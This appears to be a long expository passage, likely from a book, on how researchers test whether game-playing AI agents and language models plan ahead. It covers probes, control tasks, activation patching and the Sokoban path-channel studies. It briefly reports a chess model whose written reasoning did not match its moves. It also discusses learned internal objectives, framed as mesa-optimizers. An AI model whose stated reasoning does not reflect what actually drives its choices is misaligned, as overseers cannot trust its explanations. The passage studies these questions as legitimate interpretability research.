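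How a language model is trained affects whether its written reasoning matches its moves. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) taught chess to a model with 7 billion parameters, then improved it by reinforcement learning. When the first stage consisted mainly of positions paired with single best moves, the model became strong, but its reasoning was inconsistent with its moves. When the first stage used lines of four to six moves, the model became about as strong and its reasoning agreed with its moves. A long analysis before a good move is therefore weak evidence of planning unless a test shows that changing the analysis changes the move.

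### Gains that do not come from planning

Extra computation can also make retrieval more reliable. Suppose an agent matches the position to its strategy library with some random error and finds the right entry 70% of the time. If it repeats the match nine times and takes the majority result, and the errors are independent, it finds the right entry 90% of the time without predicting any moves. In positions where a single match is right only 40% of the time, the same procedure lowers its accuracy to 27%.

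A network like the DRC may also need several rounds to process the whole board. Each layer passes information mainly between neighbouring squares, although a shortcut gives every square a summary of the whole grid. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a smaller network, DRC(1,1), which runs one layer once per action. It also improved with thinking steps, but the additional levels it solved did not have longer solutions, and they conclude that its capacity for planning is limited. Part of its improvement may come from processing the board more fully.

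An agent may also improve by trying more candidates. Jones noticed that a Hex agent with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two-thirds of the time. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its computation, and the highest number won. He suggests that each agent may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with computation, though he says the match could be a coincidence. His observation concerns training, but Chen and colleagues' language models similarly improved during play by considering more first moves.

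Extra computation may also help only by restoring the conditions of training. A DRC starts each level with an empty memory, and by its tenth action it has run ten times as many rounds of computation as it had by its first. Thinking steps before the first action put it in a state more like the one in which it makes later decisions. Similarly, a program that always trained with search may play badly without it partly because its network never chose moves on its own during training.

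### Controls

If an agent improves when given more search than it used in training, the gain can't come from restoring familiar conditions. Jones's Hex agents trained with searches of 64 positions and kept improving with larger ones, while most of MuZero's scores did not improve beyond the training amount. A lack of gain is harder to interpret, because faulty predictions like MuZero's can also prevent one.

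Testing whether extra computation helps more on puzzles with longer solutions helps to separate planning from more reliable retrieval. But longer puzzles also offer more chances to go wrong, so the gain can grow with length even if the agent never looks ahead. Suppose an agent retrieves every move and makes a fatal mistake on 1% of them, and extra computation halves that rate by making its matches more reliable. Its success rate rises from 82% to 90% on 20-move puzzles, and from 55% to 74% on 60-move puzzles.

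Scoring a single decision avoids this. Experimenters could build puzzles in which the first push decides whether the puzzle can be solved, and the tempting push leads to a trap 5, 10 or 20 moves later. The puzzles should look equally familiar and offer the same number of first pushes. If an agent needs more rounds to avoid the later traps than the earlier ones, it is probably planning ahead. An agent that uses the extra rounds only to repeat its match against memory should need no more of them for a distant trap than for a near one. If its stored response is the tempting push, more rounds should make it choose that push more consistently.

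For language models, researchers should also vary what the extra text contains. They could replace the analysis with irrelevant writing of the same length, or change the opponent's predicted reply in one line of play so that a different first move becomes best. Any improvement that remains with the irrelevant writing comes from the extra computation or the delay rather than the written analysis. If the model switches to the new best move after the predicted reply changes, it is using that prediction to choose.

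## Reading future moves from a network's activity

If an agent works out future moves before it acts, its network's activity should contain some trace of them, which researchers look for with probes. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the agent's future moves, but those moves can be predictable even if the agent doesn't plan.

### How to build a probe

Researchers first choose what to predict, such as the direction a maze agent will move five steps later. They let the agent play many games and record its network's activity at every step as a list of numbers. After each game, they label each recording with the direction the agent moved five steps later. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the recordings, without changing the agent's network, and test the classifier on new games.

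The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which calculates

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Each row of W contains the weights for one possible answer, and b adds a constant to each total. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. If the totals for up, down, left and right are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the probe gives "up" a probability of 71%. A linear probe only weighs and adds the numbers it receives, so it can do little calculation of its own. The smallest probes that Bush and colleagues used on a Sokoban agent have just 160 adjustable numbers.

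Some probes read the current state of the game from a network's activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known case, Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the whole board from its activity. An agent needs to represent the board both to plan and to match it against a strategy library, so recovering the board doesn't show which of the two the agent is doing.

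Other probes test for the outcome, such as who will win or how far away the goal is. These don't reveal a plan either, since an agent like the earlier one at the junction can store a high value for a turn without storing where it leads. Only a probe for the agent's own future actions gives direct evidence about plans.

### A predictable agent without a plan

Suppose an agent walks through a maze of 60 squares and always follows the right-hand wall, so its next move depends only on the walls around it. It can face in four directions, which makes 240 combinations of square and heading, and its network has one unit that is active for each combination.

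A linear probe can learn to predict the agent's move ten steps ahead. The agent always follows the same route from a given square and heading, so the probe only has to learn one answer for each of the 240 units. It will be right every time, even though the agent never considers a future move and would walk past an exit two squares to its left.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) makes the same point with a language model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos requires no planning.

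### Controls

The first control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. In the maze, a probe that received only the square and heading would also be right every time, which shows that the network's activity adds nothing to the prediction. The second control is to train the probe on the activity of an untrained network of the same design. A network with random weights still passes on much of its input, so a probe can read some information from it before it has learned anything.

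*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test of whether a probe is learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activity. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activity. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probe to predict that instead. The activity can't contain these random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones selectivity.

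| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was hardly better at the real task but far better at memorizing. In the maze, an experimenter could assign a random move to each combination of square and heading. The linear probe would also learn those moves perfectly, so its selectivity would be zero.

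Researchers disagree about whether to limit a probe's size. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to penalizing memorization and argues that a more complex probe is less likely to misjudge what a model has learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that does not require tuning the probe's size by hand. The case for small probes is stronger when looking for plans, because a large enough probe that can read the board could work out good moves for itself and so predict a competent agent's moves whether or not the agent plans.

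Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, varied the size of their probes to check whether the probes were working out the moves themselves. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal, and trained probes with one, two and four layers to predict its next ten moves. The probes predicted all ten at once, so they could not use one predicted move to guess the next. The four-layer probe did not consistently beat the smaller ones, which suggests that the probes were not solving the grids themselves.

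The two-layer probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activity recorded after the model had written its reasoning. Its accuracy fell quickly for moves further ahead. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves was 7.3%, from activity recorded before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues compare this with random guessing among four directions, which would succeed about 0.1% of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat, because in an open grid, a probe that detected only that the goal lay up and to the right could guess between those two directions and succeed about 3% of the time.

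Another useful control is a task that needs little planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested probes for future words on ordinary text before looking for planned rhymes. The probes' accuracy fell steadily the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens it was about the same as guessing based on how common each token is. Probes therefore cannot always read future words from a language model's activity.

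Researchers can also run the same probe on an agent that probably doesn't plan. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the next five actions of several Sokoban agents. For MuZero, their predictor got all five right 40% of the time from the board and current action alone, and 87% of the time when it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero's search had visited most. For IMPALA, an agent they classify as non-planning, adding the network's activity also improved the predictions moderately. The activity may describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from, so beating a probe on the raw input is not enough to show that the network contains a plan.

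None of these controls shows that the agent uses the information a probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still read the tense of new sentences from that network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses.

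### What OpenAI Five expected to happen

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to invade each other's base. An average game lasts about 40 minutes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It chose its actions with recurrent networks, one for each character, and had no separate search program.

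Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained probes on these networks' memory, reasoning that any long-term plan would have to be stored there. The probes, which had more than one layer, predicted:

- which enemy buildings the character would attack and which parts of the map it would reach
- when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings
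- future gold, kills and deaths, and the character's wealth compared with its teammates'
- the chance of winning

For events such as destroying a tower, the probe learned to predict a target value that is near 1 just before the event and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. The game ran at 256 steps per 34 seconds, so the target is about 0.78 at 30 seconds before the event and 0.47 at 90 seconds before.

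Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against OG, the world champions, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the AI team was about to carry it out. In another game, the probes predicted an attack on a tower, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy character came to defend it.

These results don't rule out habit. The probes would make the same predictions for an agent that always attacks the middle towers when its team is ahead and retreats when a defender arrives. They also predicted the enemy's successes, which the agent had not planned, so they can evidently detect what the agent expects as well as what it intends.

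Raiman and colleagues mainly compared versions of the agent from different stages of training. On 1,000 self-play games, probes on later versions predicted more events and predicted them earlier. This makes it unlikely that the predictions came entirely from what the probes themselves learned, but training also makes an agent's habits more regular and so easier to predict. The researchers did not report a control task or a probe on the raw game state, and they did not alter the agent's memory to see whether the team would attack somewhere else.

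### A language model learns tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used probes to find out what reinforcement learning changes inside a language model. They trained three small models on tic-tac-toe, rewarding them for legal moves, best moves and correctly formatted answers. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can calculate the best move in each one.

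The strongest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose the best move in 8.0% of positions before training and 75.6% after, when the prompt described the board in words. When the prompt drew the board with text characters, the trained model reached only 50.3%. The model had not simply memorized positions, since it scored 71.9% on test boards and 72.9% on training boards in a version of the experiment where no test board was a rotation or reflection of a training board.

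The trained model's choices were still inconsistent. If one board is a rotation or reflection of another and each has a single best move, an agent that searches to the end of the game will always choose corresponding moves. The model did so on only 60% to 63% of such pairs.

Nagar and Tan trained linear probes on the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. The table shows the probes' scores in a middle layer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

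| Property of the board | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared pattern in a row, column or diagonal | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Strategic situation, such as "must block" or "guaranteed win" | 0.69 | 0.68 |

As a control, Nagar and Tan shuffled the labels 999 times and retrained a similar probe each time. For the strategic situation, the best shuffled score was 0.56, compared with 0.65 for the real labels. The model therefore had some strategic information. Training did not add to it, but did change how strongly other properties, especially the stage of the game, shaped the activity in the middle layers. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to make better use of information already in the prompt and did not develop new strategic concepts.

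They also used activation patching to find where the model settles on its move. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. Without patching, the model answered with the other board's best move in 10 pairs. When they copied the other board's activity at the answer position into layer 25 of 28, the model gave that move in 66 pairs. When the activity came from an unrelated board, the model gave that board's move in only 12 cases. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

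The patching shows that the late activity determines the answer, but by that point the activity may contain little more than the chosen move, so the patching doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Nagar and Tan also acknowledge that the probes can't detect anything the model works out while writing. In one case, the model wrote that if O took a certain square, X would have to block elsewhere, and it then chose the best move. But it also misdescribed the board, so the written plan may not have produced the choice. The study is good evidence that training did not improve the model's grasp of strategy before it began to write, but weaker evidence that the model never looks ahead.

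### Values that do not decide the action

An agent may represent which action is better and still choose a worse one. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in three language models, using two tasks. In the first, the model crosses a 5-by-5 grid towards a goal. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In the second, the model uses a simulated shopping site to find and buy a product that fits a description.

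In the grid, Luo and colleagues defined an action's value by the length of the shortest known route to the goal after taking it, treating unseen squares as free. They trained a linear probe to read the values of all four moves from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. On the shopping site, they estimated the value of clicking a product by letting the model continue 40 times and averaging the rewards. They then used a probe to pick the better of two products. The table shows how often the probe and the model were right in the same situations.

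| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

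In the grid, the probe was right almost every time, while the models often walked back and forth between the same squares. The probe also ranked the moves correctly when a known obstacle required a detour, so it could not have relied on the straight-line direction of the goal. But the researchers trained it on correct answers, and the prompt contained everything needed to calculate them, so the probe may have learned to do the calculation itself. The researchers compared the probe with a rule of thumb that counts the squares to the goal and ignores obstacles. A probe on the raw map would be a stricter comparison.

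Luo and colleagues then tested whether changing the represented values would change the models' choices. They first altered the activity just enough to change the values the probe read, but this had little effect on the models' preferences. Evidently, a probe can read a value from activity that does not determine the decision.

A second method involved recording how a model's activity changed when the prompt marked a square as blocked instead of free, and learning which changes in activity went with which changes in value. Adding these activity changes to the later layers shifted the models' preferences towards the better action more consistently than the first method did. Random changes of the same size did not reproduce the pattern.

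When Luo and colleagues used the probe to pick the better action and the second method to push the model towards it, success on 100 new grids rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Some of the gain may come from a rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe rated highest. Even so, the results show that a network's activity can contain information about the future that has too little influence on what the agent does. They don't show a plan, because a value rates an action without specifying which actions should follow it.

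### Changing the represented plan

To show that a decoded sequence of moves is a plan, researchers have to change its representation in the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in language models. The model's representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

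Researchers found a case that meets both conditions on a small scale. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters continues with "an" because its activity already represents the coming word, "accountant". When the researchers removed that activity, "an" became less likely. When a model failed to write "an", strengthening the activity for the coming word made "an" more likely.

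In another experiment, a successful probe failed this kind of test. Several models had to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and for some models a probe could predict the animal fairly well from activity at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen replaced that activity in every layer with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually still included the original one.

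The same two conditions apply to a game. Suppose a maze has a red door that needs a red key and a blue door that needs a blue key, and a probe predicts that the agent will go through the red door. The experimenter changes the network's activity so that the probe predicts the blue door instead. An agent that follows the represented plan should now fetch the blue key and then go through the blue door. The same change to the agent that follows the right-hand wall will alter the probe's prediction, but the agent will still turn wherever the wall turns.

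The experimenter should also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance can alter an agent's behaviour. If the agent keeps to its old route after a targeted change, that is weaker evidence, because the agent may store the plan in several places. Arghal and colleagues found that replacing activity in a single layer did not change their model's moves, while replacing it in all layers at certain positions did.

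## Inside a Sokoban agent: finding a plan and changing it

In Sokoban, researchers have run a real counterpart to the experiment with the red and blue doors. They edited an agent's planned route, and the agent took the new one.

Sokoban suits this kind of experiment because players can't undo a bad push, so an agent gains a lot by working out where a push leads. The standard collection has 900,000 training levels and separate test levels, so an agent can't rely much on memorized solutions. Each move changes only the squares next to the player. The DRC network, which earlier showed gains from thinking steps, has a grid of activity with the same shape as the board, so researchers know where to look for information about each square.

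Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on 8-by-8 boards. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each action. The agent solved 97.3% of new levels. The researchers then used probes to read its plans, watched the plans form, and edited them.

### Reading routes from single squares

The researchers guessed that a plan would take the form of a map with two notes on each square. The first gives the direction in which the agent will next enter the square, and the second gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either note can also be "never". If the agent is going to push one box right off a square and later push another up off the same square, the second note is "right" until the first push, "up" until the second, and "never" after that.

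Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these notes from the 32 numbers at one square, or from the numbers in a 3-by-3 patch of squares. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 new ones. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

Most squares carry the note "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. For this reason, the researchers used the F1 score. For "up", it combines the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct with the share of true "up" squares that the probe finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the average over the four directions for the network's last layer.

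| Prediction | Activity, one square | Raw board, one square | Activity, 3 by 3 patch | Raw board, 3 by 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which the agent enters | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Direction in which a box leaves | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The control is weaker than it looks, because a raw-board probe receives only the contents of a few squares, while the activity at a square already includes information from across the board. When Bush and colleagues enlarged the patches to as many as 7 by 7 squares, the raw-board probes improved much more than the others. The stronger evidence is that a single square's activity is nearly enough. A linear probe given 32 numbers can't trace a route across the board, so the network must have done most of the tracing itself.

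Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a sequence of actions, one for each coming step. They trained probes on an entire layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many adjustable numbers as the single-square probes, but only slightly outperformed control probes trained on the raw board. The agent seems to store a map of routes rather than an ordered list of actions.

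### Watching the routes form

The network updates its activity in rounds, so the researchers could read the map after every round and watch it change. Several routes grew at the same time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Growing routes from both ends is known as bidirectional search. It saves time because a ten-square route that grows by one square at each end per round is complete after five rounds instead of ten.

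The agent also revised its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few rounds, a longer route replaced the short one on the map. In another level, the map showed two boxes going to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. The agent then redirected the other box to a different target.

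These are selected examples, and a person looking at arrows on a board may see more purpose than is there. Bush and colleagues therefore also measured how accurate the maps were. They made the agent wait five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and compared the map after each round with what the agent later did. The maps became steadily more accurate.

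The researchers also ran a test much like the one proposed earlier, in which the first push decides whether a puzzle can be solved. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

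| Corridor length, in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The agent needed extra steps for longer corridors, which suggests planning rather than more reliable retrieval. The maps show that during those steps, the agent's planned path grew back from the far box. When the path reached the mouth of the corridor, the plan changed from sealing the corridor to pushing the near box aside.

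The maps and the benefit from thinking steps also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Versions with more readable maps solved more additional levels when given five thinking steps. This is weak evidence by itself, because many abilities improve early in training and would correlate in the same way. The versions that gained from thinking steps were also the ones whose maps improved during those steps, which makes the evidence stronger.

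Altered levels gave mixed results. The agent planned sensible routes in levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. It also planned routes on boards that didn't include the agent, though on some of these boards the finished plan later faded. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed its route in three of the five examples they show and kept the old route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones. Saariluoma's chess players made a similar mistake when a familiar mate kept them from finding a shorter one.

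### Editing the route

None of this proves that the agent uses the map. To test that, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers then changed the network's activity at chosen squares with the formula

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k

where g(x, y) is the list of 32 numbers at a square and w_k is the list of weights that the probe uses for answer k, such as "down" or "never".

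For example, suppose each square has only two numbers and the probe chooses between two answers. Its weights are (2, 0) for "down" and (0, 2) for "never". The first square of the long route holds (0, 1). The probe multiplies each of the square's numbers by the matching weight and adds the results. The totals are 0 for "down" and 2 for "never", which gives "down" a 12% probability. Adding the weights for "down" changes the square to (2, 1). The totals become 4 and 2, and the probability of "down" rises to 88%.

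As with the agent that follows the right-hand wall, a change in the probe's reading need not change the route.

In one level, the agent has to take either a short path or a long one to the part of the board that holds all the boxes and targets. The researchers added the "never" weights to the squares along the short path and the "down" weights to the first square of the long one. They repeated the "never" edit at every step, and the "down" edit until the agent entered that square. Four steps into the game, the map showed the agent following the long path. The edit had marked only the first square of that path, so the network had filled in the rest.

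In other levels, the agent had to push a box along the longer of two routes. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels of each type and counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using weights from untrained, random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
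|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets of weights. They probably succeeded so often because the edit covers the whole short route, so even a meaningless disturbance there may drive the agent off it. Their success makes the box result in layer 1 fairly modest, but random disturbance explains very little of the effect on boxes in layer 3.

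Another experiment is closer to the case of the coloured keys, because the researchers edited a later step and looked for a change in an earlier one. They used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent always sealed when it had no thinking steps. They marked the square at the mouth of the corridor as one that the agent would enter, and left the notes about boxes alone. The agent could then solve levels it had always failed, by first pushing the near box out of the way. This edit worked well in layer 2, where marking the box's new direction directly was no better than a random edit. Marking the direction worked much better in layer 3. Bush and colleagues infer that the network checks its planned path against its planned pushes somewhere between these layers.

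### How the network extends a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that produces these routes. They studied a DRC(3,3) network from the group's 2024 study of thinking steps. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 hold parts of routes, which they called path channels. In a "box right" channel, which can be read without a probe, high activity on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

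Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover pushes 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the map represent two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions, because a short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. Once the agent has made the first push, the second moves into a short-term channel.

The network extends routes using kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network uses to combine information from neighbouring squares. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and a target is on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1 to 6. The network's input weights first mark "right" on square 1 and on square 6, beside the target. A forward kernel copies the mark one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. The marks reach squares 2 and 5, then 3 and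 4, which completes the route. Other kernels copy a mark from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight.

Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a route from growing through them. These values also let the network abandon a dead end. In one 20-by-20 level, the route growing back from the target went straight on at a fork, turned at a wall, and then ran into another wall. Activity at that second wall became strongly negative, and the kernels that normally extend a route carried the negative value back along it. The branch weakened until the other branch from the fork replaced it and joined the route coming from the box.

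Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by forcing the activity at the wall to be positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a route had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activity. Making that square's activity positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

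One of those uses is choosing between routes. When a box can go down or right, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one soon shuts off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed on the map.

### How much of the network this explains

To test how much the agent depends on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that different channels carried over from the previous step, while still letting the current board affect them.

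| Channels erased | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The fair comparison is between equal numbers of channels, and it shows that the path channels hold most of the lasting information the agent needs. The other channels still matter a little. They include four that pick out the agent's next action and four that spread it across the board, where the output layers read it. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels.

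Taufeeque and colleagues' channel labels are also approximate. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's later moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for channels about boxes and 0.51 for channels about the agent. When they used only the objects, the correlation was below 0.2 for every channel. They can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

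The account explains why the agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. The marks on a route fade as it gets longer, because the network learned weights just strong enough for small boards. This fading was a bigger problem than the new output layers. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the routes by 1.2, the agent solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 could leave the plan going round in a loop. Researchers can use the account to choose which weights to change and roughly predict the result, which is a harder test of an explanation than only describing what the network does.

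The group trained four more networks from different random starting points, and all four also developed path channels and extension kernels. This design therefore tends to learn the same method in Sokoban.

### Whether it deserves the name search

A network can search by copying marks from square to square, even though each copy is a local step, because conventional search programs also extend each path one step at a time. The stronger evidence of search is that the result of following a path affects the network's choice, as the experiment with the wall shows. The network also keeps several routes for a box and drops those that fail, so it compares lines of play, as search requires.

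The network searches over routes for single boxes, with some correction when two routes conflict. A conventional Sokoban program searches more broadly, representing the whole board after each push and trying the boxes in different orders. Neither study shows the network doing this. Its narrower search may explain why the 2024 study found no relation between the number of positions that the A* algorithm examined and the number of thinking steps the agent needed. If all the routes grow at once, the time needed should depend on their length rather than on how many positions a conventional search would visit.

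The network's method of evaluating plans is even cruder. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two half-finished routes from one box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. It chose the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. So the network usually picks short routes because they usually connect first. It doesn't add up the penalties along a route, although it lost 0.1 points for every step in training.

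This barely meets the condition that a planner evaluates its plans by their predicted consequences, which here are whether a box can get through and whether the route reaches a target. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as a mesa-optimizer, the kind of network that Hubinger and colleagues worried about, with a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the reward it was trained on. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but the evidence for an internal objective is weaker, because what they call a value could equally be the strength of a signal in a competition between routes.

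Even on the narrow reading, retrieval explains this agent poorly. Its kernels store what one push does to a box, and the same few weights apply at every square of every level. The agent builds each route anew from these steps. It may still have learned habits for choosing between boxes, which one would expect to find in the unexplained parts of the network.

### Beyond one network and one game

The DRC design helped the agent a lot by giving it a map in the shape of the board, the same weights at every square and several rounds of computation per move. Bush and colleagues tried to find out how much of this help was necessary.

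One of their agents had a single layer that ran nine times before each action, and another had nine layers that each ran once. The probes could read routes from both, and editing the routes changed what the agents did. The single-layer agent solved 84.9% of new levels, compared with 94.2% for the nine-layer agent. Five thinking steps improved the single-layer agent's result on medium levels by only 0.8%, compared with 5.3% for the nine-layer agent.

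Bush and colleagues also trained a network with no memory, a ResNet of 24 blocks in a row. It can't use thinking steps, but it built its routes from block to block. The routes for boxes became more readable until about the tenth block, and the agent's own path until about the sixteenth. Edits in the first block steered it very successfully in both types of level. In two of the four examples they show, it had found a working plan by the tenth block. A network that computes its move in a single pass can therefore still plan, and a test of extra computing time could not have revealed this.

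All these networks played Sokoban and process the board as a grid. Bush and colleagues tried only one other game, Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They report preliminary evidence of planning from probes there, but it is also a grid world. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In chess, a bishop can cross the board in one move and an opponent replies, so a kernel that extends a path by one square would help little. The general procedure of reading a plan, watching it form and editing it should carry over to other games, but researchers would first have to guess how the agent represents its plans. Bush and colleagues would have found almost nothing if they had looked only for which action the agent planned to take at each future step.

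AI agents have since tried to make these discoveries themselves. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban agent to a group of six AI agents in a research environment called Station and asked them whether it forms internal plans. Du and Chung withheld the results of Bush and colleagues, whose paper Chung also co-wrote, and turned off web access. Before the runs, they divided those results into 11 findings. A language model judged how many of the findings each final report stated and supported with evidence.

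| Type of finding | Share recovered, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| What probes can read from the network | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 63.9% |
| What happens when plans are edited | 60.5% |
| All 11 findings | 75.8% |

Other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, often because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early and never overcame that mistake. The Station agents didn't discover that routes grow from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues found the kernels responsible for this growth, so the agents' failure to discover it is no reason to doubt it, but it suggests that an investigator can easily find a plan and miss the method that produced it.

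The exercise has some value as a check on the original work, because investigators who chose their own experiments also found readable plans, and some steered the agent. But the investigating models may have seen the paper in their training data, as Du and Chung acknowledge, so they may have known what to look for. They also studied Sokoban again, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to other games.

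## Inside a chess network: look-ahead that can be overruled

Looking for a plan is harder in chess than in Sokoban, but researchers have found signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which they ran without tree search. They have also found positions where the network seems to work out the winning move but then plays a different one.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats tokens, keeping a list of 768 numbers for each square. In every layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares, and then another step processes each square separately. Finally, the network scores each move using only the numbers for the squares where the piece starts and lands. The network is an amortized planner, meaning that it learned to match the choices of a search.

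Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network reads its current move from two squares, it might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve. They first retrained the network slightly to ignore earlier positions in the game, so that they could alter a board without inventing a history for it.

### Choosing puzzles and changing them

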